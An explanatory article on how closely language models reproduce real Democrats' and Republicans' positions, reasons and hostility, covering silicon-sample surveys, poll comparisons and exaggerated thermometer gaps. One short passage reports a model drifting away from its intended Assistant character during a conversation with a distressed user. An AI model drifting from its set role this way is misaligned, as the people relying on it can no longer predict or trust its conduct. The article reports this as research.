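# How faithfully language models simulate the arguments of real political opponents

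## What it means to simulate a political opponent

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When a user asks it to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, it produces opinions, arguments and phrasing to match. Since at least 2022, researchers have used these simulated partisans as stand-ins for survey respondents, as writers of party arguments, and as conversation partners for people who would rather not talk to real partisans. Whether the results can be trusted depends on their fidelity, meaning how closely a simulation matches the group it represents. Most of the research comes from the United States, so that group is usually Democrats or Republicans. A person's "out-party" is the party they oppose.

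### How a model comes to speak as a partisan

Building a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model practices predicting text from an enormous body of human writing. It receives the opening of a news article, speech or forum thread and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve similar predictions. The result is a conditional probability distribution, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), which gives the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is unlikely to, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat".

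Someone who posts twice in a thread on gun laws will probably write both posts in a similar vein, so a program that has picked up what sort of person wrote the first will predict the second better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, with their goals, tempers and styles. Such a character is usually called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts, even if the speaker writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends. Because traits, values and style go together, a model needs only a few clues to simulate a whole outlook. A party label is a strong clue, though presumably a contaminated one, because the training text also includes what the party's enemies wrote about it.

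A pre-trained model has no settled character until post-training gives it one. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies, which produces the familiar default manner of chatbots. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage refines one of the many characters the model can simulate, without changing the basic mechanism of simulation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of their account for lay readers, compares these characters to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss without supposing that he exists. Neither version treats the theory as complete, and it may fit future models less well if they undergo heavier post-training.

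A language model's default AI persona can be hard to shift. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) wanted fictional life stories from two current models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B. When prompted only with "Tell me about yourself", the models described an AI, so the researchers had to ask for the voice of a randomly chosen American adult.

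To get a partisan, then, a researcher writes a persona prompt: an instruction to answer as a person with given traits. A short one, invented here in the style that Bang and colleagues use, might read:

> You are a 58-year-old woman from rural Ohio. You left school at eighteen. You consider yourself a strong Republican. Answer the question below as this woman would.

A prompt changes the text that the model continues, and so the probabilities of everything that follows, but it leaves the model itself unchanged. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, unfinished first-person self-descriptions that stopped where the speaker was about to list four words for one of the parties. When the speaker was a white, male, strong Republican, GPT-3 filled in "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist" for Democrats, and when the speaker was a Hispanic, male, strong Democrat, it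 filled in "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic" for Republicans. Because both lists came from the same model, Argyle and colleagues hold that a model has many biases rather than one, and that the context determines which of them appear.

A model prompted to adopt a persona may not behave like that persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the persona a prompt requests from the behaviour the model then shows, and the two can also diverge over time. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its Assistant character as a simulated user described emotional distress. A partisan persona might drift similarly during a long exchange, which a single survey question would not reveal.

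### Surveys, party arguments and conversations

In survey work, researchers give the model a persona prompt followed by a question with numbered options, and the model returns a number. For the two open models, whose probabilities can be inspected, Bang and colleagues read the probability of each digit and drew an answer from that distribution. Researchers call the set of answers collected this way under many persona prompts a silicon sample. Some set-ups also ask the model for a reason. The instruction in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), for example, has separate fields for the reason and the chosen option.

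Arguing in a partisan's voice is a different task from representing what partisans believe. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, write arguments of about 187 words on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. Their prompt told the model to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments that such a partisan would find persuasive. The model had to do this for any stance it received, including ones the party does not traditionally hold, so some messages argued in a Democrat's language that American elections are rigged. This makes sense as a test of persuasion, but the messages would be worthless as a portrait of what Democrats believe, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not present them as one.

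In the conversational use, a person chats with a simulated member of the out-party. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, wanted a typical member, not the most eloquent one or one designed to defy the stereotype. Their first prompt, for GPT-4o, opens "You are an american consumer who identifies as a democrat" and asks for honest answers in everyday language. It lists no political positions, so the model had to supply them all. A longer prompt, for the later GPT-5.2-mini, tells the bot to admit that it is a bot, lead with stories, grant what is reasonable on the other side, and be warm and a little self-deprecating. These additions set much of the bot's manner in advance, and they describe a pleasant partisan who may concede more than a typical one would.

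### Positions, spread, reasons and manner

A simulation can match a group in one respect and miss it in another, so "Does it sound like a Republican?" is too coarse a question. Four respects matter here.

- **Positions** are what the group thinks about an issue, which researchers usually summarise as an average or a majority.
- **The spread of positions** is how far members differ among themselves. It includes how their views hang together: as Bang and colleagues recount, political scientists have long held that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that ideological consistency is mainly a trait of the politically engaged.
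- **Reasons** are the considerations that members offer for a position, each with its proper weight.
- **The way of arguing** is tone, vocabulary, the use of anecdotes or statistics, and the readiness to give ground.

It is easy to overlook how much weight a simulated partisan gives each reason. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) uses the term "argument salience" for how a reply distributes its emphasis over the arguments it contains. A reply can mention both sides and get every fact right but still favor one side by putting its arguments earlier, giving them more space or stating them more confidently. A simulated partisan can likewise list the right reasons for a party's position but stress the ones its members hardly care about.

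An invented example shows how the four can differ. Each of a party's 100 members rates a proposal to require a licence for every handgun purchase, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). A model then simulates the same 100 people.

| Rating | Real members | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.4 |

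The average is exactly right. But the 40 members who strongly oppose licences have vanished, and so have the 30 who favour them.

Even if someone corrects the numbers so that the two columns agree, the simulated opponents can still give the wrong reasons. Of the 60 real opponents, for example, 35 might talk about defending a home far from the nearest police station, 15 might fear that a list of licence holders would lead to confiscation, and 10 might cite the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms. Nearly all the simulated opponents might cite the Second Amendment. If someone corrects the reasons too, the manner may still be wrong. The real opponents might describe a break-in down the road and lose patience with follow-up questions, while the simulated ones write tidy paragraphs that weigh each consideration.

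A simulation can also sound right but get the party's position wrong. It might reproduce the stories, impatience and idiom perfectly, yet oppose even a background check, which most members of this imaginary party accept. Many readers would trust it more than the tidy version, which is a reason for caution about any test that measures only whether people can tell a simulation from the real thing. Argyle and colleagues include such a test among their criteria for what they call algorithmic fidelity, but they also require that the output suit the traits in the prompt and reproduce the patterns that link ideas, demographics and behaviour in real people.

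The most damaging failure depends on how the simulation is used. A pollster can tolerate stiff prose but not the loss of 30 supporters in every 100 members. Someone who talks to a simulated opponent to understand their neighbours also needs the reasons and manner to be accurate. They will never see the range of views within the group, because a conversation with one bot is a sample of one.

### Typical arguments and strongest arguments

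Even a simulation meant to give the right reasons can present either a group's typical argument, which its members offer most often, or its strongest, which best survives objections. There is no reason to expect these to coincide, because few people choose their political arguments to withstand hostile questioning.

In the invented party, the typical argument against licences might be that criminals will not apply for them, so the law burdens only honest people. A stronger argument is that a licence takes weeks, and a woman who has just left a violent partner may need protection immediately. Most members would adopt that argument on hearing it, even if few had thought of it. That makes it a steelman, which for judging fidelity means the strongest version of a position that its real holders would still accept as their own.

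Other writers use "steelman" more loosely. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* explains that the word began as the opposite of "straw man", a weak version of a view that a critic sets up to knock down. A commenter on Econlib's *Strawmen, steelmen, and bad faith* distinguishes between reading someone's actual argument as generously as the words allow and replacing it with a better argument for the same conclusion. *In favor of steelmanning* goes further and lets the steelmanner decide what counts as strongest. It treats steelmanning as a way to improve one's own thinking and advises readers to "worry less about fidelity".

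That advice may suit a private exercise, but it produces inaccurate portraits of opponents. A left-leaning critic might decide that the best case against licences is that the police would refuse them mostly to poor and black applicants. The critic has then reached the party's conclusion through their own argument, which many members would not recognise. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* gives a similar example, in which an ancient Roman meets a modern progressive's opinions and charitably finds Roman grounds for them. The Roman ends up thinking well of the progressive without having learned how progressives think.

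A steelman can also serve the critic's purposes more than the opponent's. In the Noahpinion post *Against steelmanning*, the commentator Noah Smith recounts declining a request to present Donald Trump's ideas in their best form. The person who asked thought readers would find Smith's criticism more convincing once they had seen his good faith.

An accurate simulation has the opposite weakness, because it can make a party's case look worse than it is. If most members argue that criminals will not apply for licences, a faithful simulation will repeat that argument, and an opponent with a ready answer may conclude that the party has no better one. In a passage reproduced in *What are the limits of the weak man*, the writer Julian Sanchez uses the term "weak man" for taking the weakest argument that people actually make and treating it as their best or only one. The same page gives a scale from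 the economist Bryan Caplan, which runs from attacking a foolish position that no adherent holds to attacking one that most adherents hold. The second kind of attack describes the group fairly, but that description is still a poor guide to whether the group is right.

So the right kind of argument for a model to give depends on what the user needs. A survey researcher, or anyone trying to predict how real voters will react, wants the typical argument, while a legislator checking a bill for flaws wants the strongest. If a user only asks the model to argue like a Republican, it's unclear which kind they want, and the Assistant's training in accuracy and thoughtfulness may well make the answer more polished than what most Republicans, or most Democrats, would say.

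### Why the question matters

Many Americans have little contact with supporters of the other party, partly by choice. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite smartphone location data showing that Thanksgiving dinners across party lines ended earlier than dinners within one party, and research in which both liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid hearing opposing opinions. Talking to a chatbot is easier, and a Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults use chatbots, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

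Political use is less common. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, in which 8% were using chatbots to learn about that year's elections. Candidates' positions were among the things they most often looked up. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. It was 16% among people on the far left and 15% among those on the far right. The most popular use was asking follow-up questions, and a reader might use one to ask why anyone would support what a story describes. But only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States.

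These surveys count people who look up news and candidates, not people who ask for the other side's case. People may come to meet their opponents' views more often through a model than through the opponents themselves, but this is still a conjecture. It is plausible for someone who hardly ever talks politics with the out-party, since a handful of questions to a chatbot would be enough to make it true. Such a person is also badly placed to notice mistakes. Someone without Republican friends, for example, has nobody to compare a simulated Republican with. Lira Luttges and colleagues acknowledge that their own method carries this risk, since a persuasive bot that caricatured the out-party would entrench the misperceptions that contact is supposed to correct.

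## Simulated partisans in opinion surveys, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can check simulated partisans against large surveys, which record how thousands of real Republicans and Democrats answered a question. They put the same question to a "silicon sample" of simulated respondents and compare the answers. These tests mostly measure the positions people hold and how widely those positions vary, because numbered options reveal little about people's reasons or how they express them. Early results were encouraging. Results from 2025 and 2026 were much less so, and they conflict on whether models make groups look too different or too alike.

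### The early evidence for silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* supplied the main concept, algorithmic fidelity, which Argyle and colleagues define as how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They do not expect a model to predict any one person's answers. Under their four criteria, a model's answers should pass for human ones, suit the traits in the prompt (so that a reader can infer, say, the speaker's party), follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content, and reproduce the patterns in human data.

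Argyle and colleagues give no pass mark for any of these. They ask for repeated support across several data sources, measures and groups.

They also had to deal with the fact that people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. Their solution was to take the mix of people from a representative survey and only the opinions from the model. If B is a backstory (a person's age, race, party and so on) and V is a vote, the estimate is

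P(V) = Σ P_model(V | B) × P_survey(B),

where the sum runs over all the backstories. The survey guarantees the second factor. Everything then depends on the first, which is the model's estimate of how a person with a given backstory votes.

The first of their three studies used the four-word party descriptions mentioned earlier. GPT-3 wrote a list to match each respondent in an existing survey, and 2,873 people judged 7,675 human and generated lists without knowing which were which. The judges thought that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, and they rated similar shares as extreme (38.6% and 39.9%). But they identified the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and only 52.2% of GPT-3's. Guessing at random between Republican, Democrat and Independent would give 33%. A model could also pass this four-word test and still fail with a paragraph of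 argument.

In the second study, Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict how respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, had voted. They gave the model up to ten facts about each person, including party, ideology, age, race and church attendance, and recorded the probability it assigned to a Republican vote. The average for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the real respondents. For Donald Trump it was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The error was largest in 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training text ended.

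Argyle and colleagues found that simulated votes closely matched real ones in all three years, with tetrachoric correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. This statistic describes how well two yes-or-no variables agree and reaches 1 when they agree perfectly. The prompts included party and ideology, which alone are enough to predict how most Americans vote, so the correlations are less impressive than they look. GPT-3's predictions matched poorly for independents who lean toward neither party, for whom party offers no clue.

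The third study is the most relevant to how a group's views relate to one another. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The human and simulated values differed by only 0.026 on average, so the simulation closely reproduced both the strong and the weak associations found in people. Argyle and colleagues, who had spent $29 generating the word lists, drew the fairly modest conclusion that researchers could try out hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human respondents.

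A model might do well on past elections simply because it has read about them. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by asking GPT-3 about COVID-19, which appeared just after the model's training text ended in October 2019. Each prompt opened with a speaker who was either "a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican" who had voted for Trump, or a liberal Democratic equivalent who had voted for Hillary Clinton. Each speaker called the other party a disaster for the country. The prompt then introduced the pandemic, named a controversy such as mask mandates, and broke off at words like "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed.

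This produced 179,000 answers, with 500 completions for each side on each of 179 wordings across 49 issues. Software scored each answer by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". Kozlowski and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the gap between the simulated sides ran in the same direction as the gap surveys of real people found in 2020. GPT-3 got the direction right in 84% of cases. To check the method, they had also asked 37 older questions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and for 35 of them, most wordings gave the right direction.

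One could reasonably have expected conservatives to demand strict COVID-19 measures. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. GPT-3's errors partly match that expectation. The conservatives it simulated were more likely than its simulated liberals to call the virus dangerous, often because they thought it was a foreign weapon, and more likely to want proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants.

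Kozlowski and colleagues also had GPT-3 explain some answers by continuing from "This is because". Simulated liberals tended to appeal to safety and to trust in scientists and government, while simulated conservatives appealed to freedom and distrusted the institutions. These reasons are familiar from 2020, but the 84% figure measures only positions, not the reasons given for them.

Together the two papers make the strongest case for the method. GPT-3 had learned which way each party leans, how its attitudes fit together, and enough of the logic to extend both to a new issue. But Kozlowski and colleagues tested the direction of opinion, not its size, so they would still count a success if 55% of real Republicans opposed a mandate and 95% of simulated ones did. Their prompts also described committed partisans whose traits all pointed the same way politically, unlike many party members.

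### How to compare two sets of answers

Measuring the size of the difference between two sets of answers requires comparing their whole distributions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. For a question with four ordered answers, this measure treats each set of answers as heaps of earth at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of heaps into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far.

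For answers on an ordered scale, the calculation adds up each group's percentages from the lowest answer to get running totals, takes the gap between the groups' totals at each step, and sums the gaps. The following groups are invented.

| Answer | Real group | Simulated group | Real running total | Simulated running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly oppose) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 |
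| 2 (somewhat oppose) | 20% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| 3 (somewhat support) | 30% | 15% | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 4 (strongly support) | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to a distance of 0.75 points on the scale. To match the simulation, the average real member would have to move three-quarters of a step toward strong support. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by the largest possible value, which is 3 on a four-point scale, and subtract the result from 1. The similarity score here is therefore 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

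In this example, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the two averages (3.0 and 3.75) because all the movement is in one direction. The measure is more useful when movements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. In the earlier handgun example, the real and simulated members both averaged 2.4, but the distance between them is 0.8 because the simulation left out both the strong opponents and the supporters.

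Santurkar and colleagues applied the measure to nine models, using about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared each model's answers with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers modestly closer to that group's, but the groups it had represented badly without such prompts generally remained worse represented than the others.

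Pollsters more often use the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in percentage points across the answer options. In the table above the gaps are 10, 15, 15 and 40 points, so the error is 20. This measure is easier to read but ignores the order of the answers, so mistaking strong supporters for mild ones adds as much to the error as mistaking them for strong opponents. It also tends to be smaller for questions with many options, because each option's share is smaller.

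### Tests against recent polls

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of human respondents, has published a series of tests of silicon samples. The first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* by the pollster G. Elliott Morris, found average errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed Trump's overall approval rating by only about four points, but it wrongly predicted that roughly a fifth of the real people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. Among Black and Hispanic respondents, its error averaged about 15 points.

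Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the best synthetic poll they could. They started with the census records of 1,000 adult citizens, which gave each simulated person a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location. The records contain no political information, so they trained statistical models on about 15,000 of Verasight's human respondents to predict each simulated person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They gave each completed profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reasoned through it and estimated the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions. They used the real respondents' answers as the benchmark.

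The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied about sevenfold between questions.

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| High-skill immigration | 4.1 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Taxes and spending in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

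The first two errors are close to the sampling error in a human poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters ask both questions constantly, and a person's party, ideology and past vote nearly determine the answers. The simulation did worse on questions where opinions depend on recent news, institutional detail or a trade-off that many people have never considered.

The simulation was less accurate by party than overall, and accuracy by party matters more for simulating opponents. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Morris and colleagues found that the model pulled each group toward an even split, making its Democrats less left-leaning and its Republicans less right-leaning than real ones. Suppose 90% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats approve of a policy, but the simulation gives 75% and 25%. If the parties are equally large, overall approval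 is 50% in both cases, so the simulated poll looks accurate overall even though it is off by 15 points for each party.

Making a silicon sample bigger barely improves its accuracy. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the overall error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points and the average error within parties stayed at around 11. More agents reduce random noise, but they don't correct the model's mistakes, because all the agents share them.

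The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, published its own test on 30 September 2026 using digital twins, which are simulated respondents each built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concluded that such surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter on replication, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. They also tended to make some answers look almost universal, so a group with a sizeable minority would appear nearly unanimous.

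Both organisations have an interest in the outcome. Verasight would lose business if companies replaced human panels with software. Pew doesn't sell surveys in the same way, but it has publicly committed to human respondents, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. But Verasight's June report includes its full prompt and the wording of all 16 questions, so readers can look for signs that the test was unfair.

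The hardest test so far used an election that had not yet happened. In November 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reported forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 personas per state, adjusted the mix to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures, and got vote probabilities from GPT-6-sol, a current OpenAI model. They froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

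| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. It measures misses in the margin between two parties, so it is a different quantity from the 6.6 points in the June test. The results were also preliminary, covering only votes counted up to 5 November.

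The polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation. Part of the gap comes from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans, which may reflect its adjustment to the 2024 result. With each method's lean removed, the remaining error is about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 14 races. Keeter (2026) found in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, though they had the direction of the election right. Still, a Senate vote should be among the easiest things to predict from someone's party, and the simulation did not match the ordinary polls.

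### Too far apart or too close together?

Pew found that simulated groups differ too much from one another. Verasight found in June that simulated parties differ too little, and in November that its simulated voters got the direction of most group differences right but understated their size. Exaggerating and understating group differences cannot both be fixed properties of language models. The tests differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

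Smith's finding about exaggeration concerns demographic groups, while the pull toward an even split in Verasight's June test appeared when Morris and colleagues sorted agents by party. They were somewhat surprised that the model did not have this problem with other fairly uniform groups, such as Black voters and young people. The difference in groups explains part of the conflict between the findings, but not all of it, because the November test found demographic differences that were too small.

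The form of the answer is a more likely cause. Suppose a model has learned exactly that 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats say yes to a question. If each simulated person gives the single most likely answer, every Republican says yes and every Democrat says no. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 and each party looks unanimous, which resembles what Pew describes. Verasight's agents instead reported probabilities, so a 70% chance could enter the total as 70%. With that method, a model that cautiously moves its estimates toward 50%, to 60% and 40%, would shrink the gap to 20 points. The same model could therefore exaggerate the gap when it gives single answers and understate it when it reports probabilities.

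Verasight's first study had GPT-4o-mini predict how each persona would respond. On a question about local zoning rules, the model overstated the support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Futurism reported from the same study that the model had greatly exaggerated one demographic bloc's disapproval of Trump. The bias toward moderate answers appeared after Morris and colleagues changed the method. In their later prompt, they ask the model how a person's demographics might modify the positions that their party implies, warn it against assuming that people have opinions, and suggest that 18% to 35% should answer "don't know" on obscure policies. These instructions are sensible, but they all encourage moderate answers.

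The way Verasight assigned party labels may have had an even larger effect. Its statistical models predicted party, ideology and past vote separately, each from demographics and place. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood are Republicans who voted for Trump and half are Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris. If one model draws each agent's party and another draws the vote, only half of the agents labelled Republican will have voted for Trump. The rest will be Republicans who voted for Harris, although the neighbourhood has no such voters. A language model given such a profile will reasonably produce a middling answer, so the simulated party will look too moderate even if the model can simulate real Republicans accurately.

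Morris and colleagues checked this step and attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error to it. But their check compared national totals, which can be right even when individual agents have the wrong combination of traits. In the invented neighbourhood, half the agents are Republicans and half voted for Trump, so the totals are exactly right despite the mismatches. Such mismatches would also explain why the errors were largest for party, which the statistical models estimated, and smaller for race, age and education, which came straight from the census. The figures of 13.8 and 11.7 points are therefore good evidence against this kind of synthetic poll, but weaker evidence about what happens when a user asks a model to speak as a Democrat or a Republican.

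The studies also differ on which party models simulate less accurately. Pew singles out Republicans, while Verasight's June test had larger errors for Democrats. These results neither confirm nor rule out the common assumption that models misrepresent conservatives in particular, because they were trained on liberal text or acquired a liberal slant in post-training. The only consistent finding is that an accurate national figure does not guarantee an accurate portrait of either party. The simplest fix, making every simulated partisan more extreme or every one more moderate, would make some set-ups less accurate.

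### Newer models and richer data

Recent tests have weakened a common defense of silicon samples, that critics used old models, although this was a fair complaint about the early studies. In Verasight's second study, adding GPT-5, voting records and an extra question about tariffs improved predictions of votes for Congress but worsened predictions of Trump's approval. In the June test, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version did about equally well, and combining a GPT model with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the error. Morris and colleagues infer that different companies' models share the same biases. The Senate forecasts came from a GPT-6 model and were still less accurate than the polls.

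With better methods, the June pipeline had about 60% less error than Verasight's first attempts on the most polarised political questions. Having the model reason step by step about each person before answering reduced the overall error from roughly 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving it current news made it less accurate on most questions, because the agents based their own opinions on the national picture and became too similar. A simulated opponent that can search the web could easily have the same problem.

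The other common reply is that a few demographic facts are not enough to simulate a person. StatSocial, which sells digital twins, makes this argument in its marketing. Its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) reports that each twin draws on the observed behaviour of a real individual, and that the twins came within 0.7 points of both candidates' shares of the 2024 popular vote. This accuracy is hard to interpret because a model's training data may include the result of a past election, and a national total can again hide errors within each party.

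Better evidence comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) recounts that these twins gave the same answer as their human counterparts 72% of the time on questions withheld from the model. When the same people answered again, they matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins achieved 88% of what was realistically possible. That is a good result, especially since matching individuals is harder than matching a national average. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* questions how far it generalises, because the evidence comes from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data. The method also requires a lot of work from the people the twins are supposed to replace, since they must first answer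 over 500 questions. Other researchers use long interviews instead.

Defenders can also point out that human surveys are an imperfect standard. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, names fake respondents as one of the year's problems for pollsters. In Britain, a team headed by academics from the London School of Economics and New York University compared a synthetic platform with seven online sampling services and 7,755 participants. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports that the platform's results closely matched those of the human panels. Market researchers who would otherwise buy answers from such panels have reason to be interested. But a platform can match a panel without matching the public, and a close overall match could hide errors that cancel out between supporters of different parties.

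Training a model further on survey answers might reduce the errors more than any prompt would. Morris and colleagues object that for a new event someone would first have to run the survey, which defeats the purpose of simulating it. This is a serious problem for pollsters, whose customers mostly want to know about new events, but less so for a simulated opponent in conversation. People argue about abortion, guns and immigration year after year, and surveys have already recorded each party's views on them.

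## Simulated partisans more hostile and extreme than real ones

A simulation exaggerates a group when it places the group further from its opponents, or from the centre, than the real group is. It can exaggerate partisans' policy positions and their dislike of the other side. Survey researchers measure the two separately because people who disagree about taxes don't necessarily dislike each other.

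### Warmth toward the two parties

The usual measure of dislike is the feeling thermometer, a question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The thermometer gap, as Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, define it, is

gap = T_in − T_out,

where T_in is a person's rating of their own party and T_out is their rating of the out-party. A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55. Political scientists use the gap to measure affective polarization, the difference between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one.

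In an early test in 2023, political scientists prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with personas based on the age, race, income, party, ideology and other traits of 7,530 real ANES respondents, then asked it for thermometer ratings. The averages for the whole sample were close to the human ones. But Michailidis and colleagues point out that the simulated subgroups were more partisan than their real counterparts. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and such errors were often 10 to 20 points.

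The ratings also varied too little. The standard deviation of the thermometer gap was about 16 points among simulated partisans and 31 among real ones. A researcher planning a survey from the simulated data would have concluded that 33 people were enough to detect the rise in the gap since 2012, but the real data showed that nearly ten times as many were needed. After OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, the same prompts produced warmer ratings in the cases that had previously received the coldest ones.

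Models much newer than GPT-3.5 still exaggerate partisan differences. On policy questions, Bang and colleagues found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of their three models, produced the widest gap. However, they tested it on only one of their three surveys, and it answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, which may have made its answers more consistently partisan.

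These results also help explain the conflict between Pew's and Verasight's findings. Bang and colleagues did not always take the two open models' most likely answer, yet the simulated parties were still too far apart. They also built their profiles from real respondents, which avoided the mismatched traits of Verasight's agents. When the profile is coherent, exaggeration seems to be the more common error.

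### Judging a group by what sets it apart

Psychologists have a possible explanation, which they first developed for people. The representativeness heuristic is a mental shortcut in which someone judges a group by the traits that most distinguish it from other groups, even if few members have them. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair among the Irish. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, against less than 2% of people worldwide. The representativeness of a trait a is the ratio

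R = P(a | group) / P(a | comparison group),

which here is more than 5. Red hair is therefore a very representative trait of the Irish, although nine in ten don't have it. The stereotype contains a "kernel of truth", because it exaggerates a real difference. Jeoung and colleagues note that other stereotypes have no such basis and come from propaganda or misinformation.

Researchers looked for the same pattern in six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. On ten ANES questions, respondents had given their own positions and guessed where each party stood. The models guessed the parties' positions too. On the health insurance question, the scale ran from 1 for a government plan to 7 for private insurance.

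| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own positions | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 |
| People's guesses | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| GPT-3.5's guesses | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 |

To measure the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues use a formula that, for the party with the higher score, amounts to

guess = real average + γ × (real gap between the parties).

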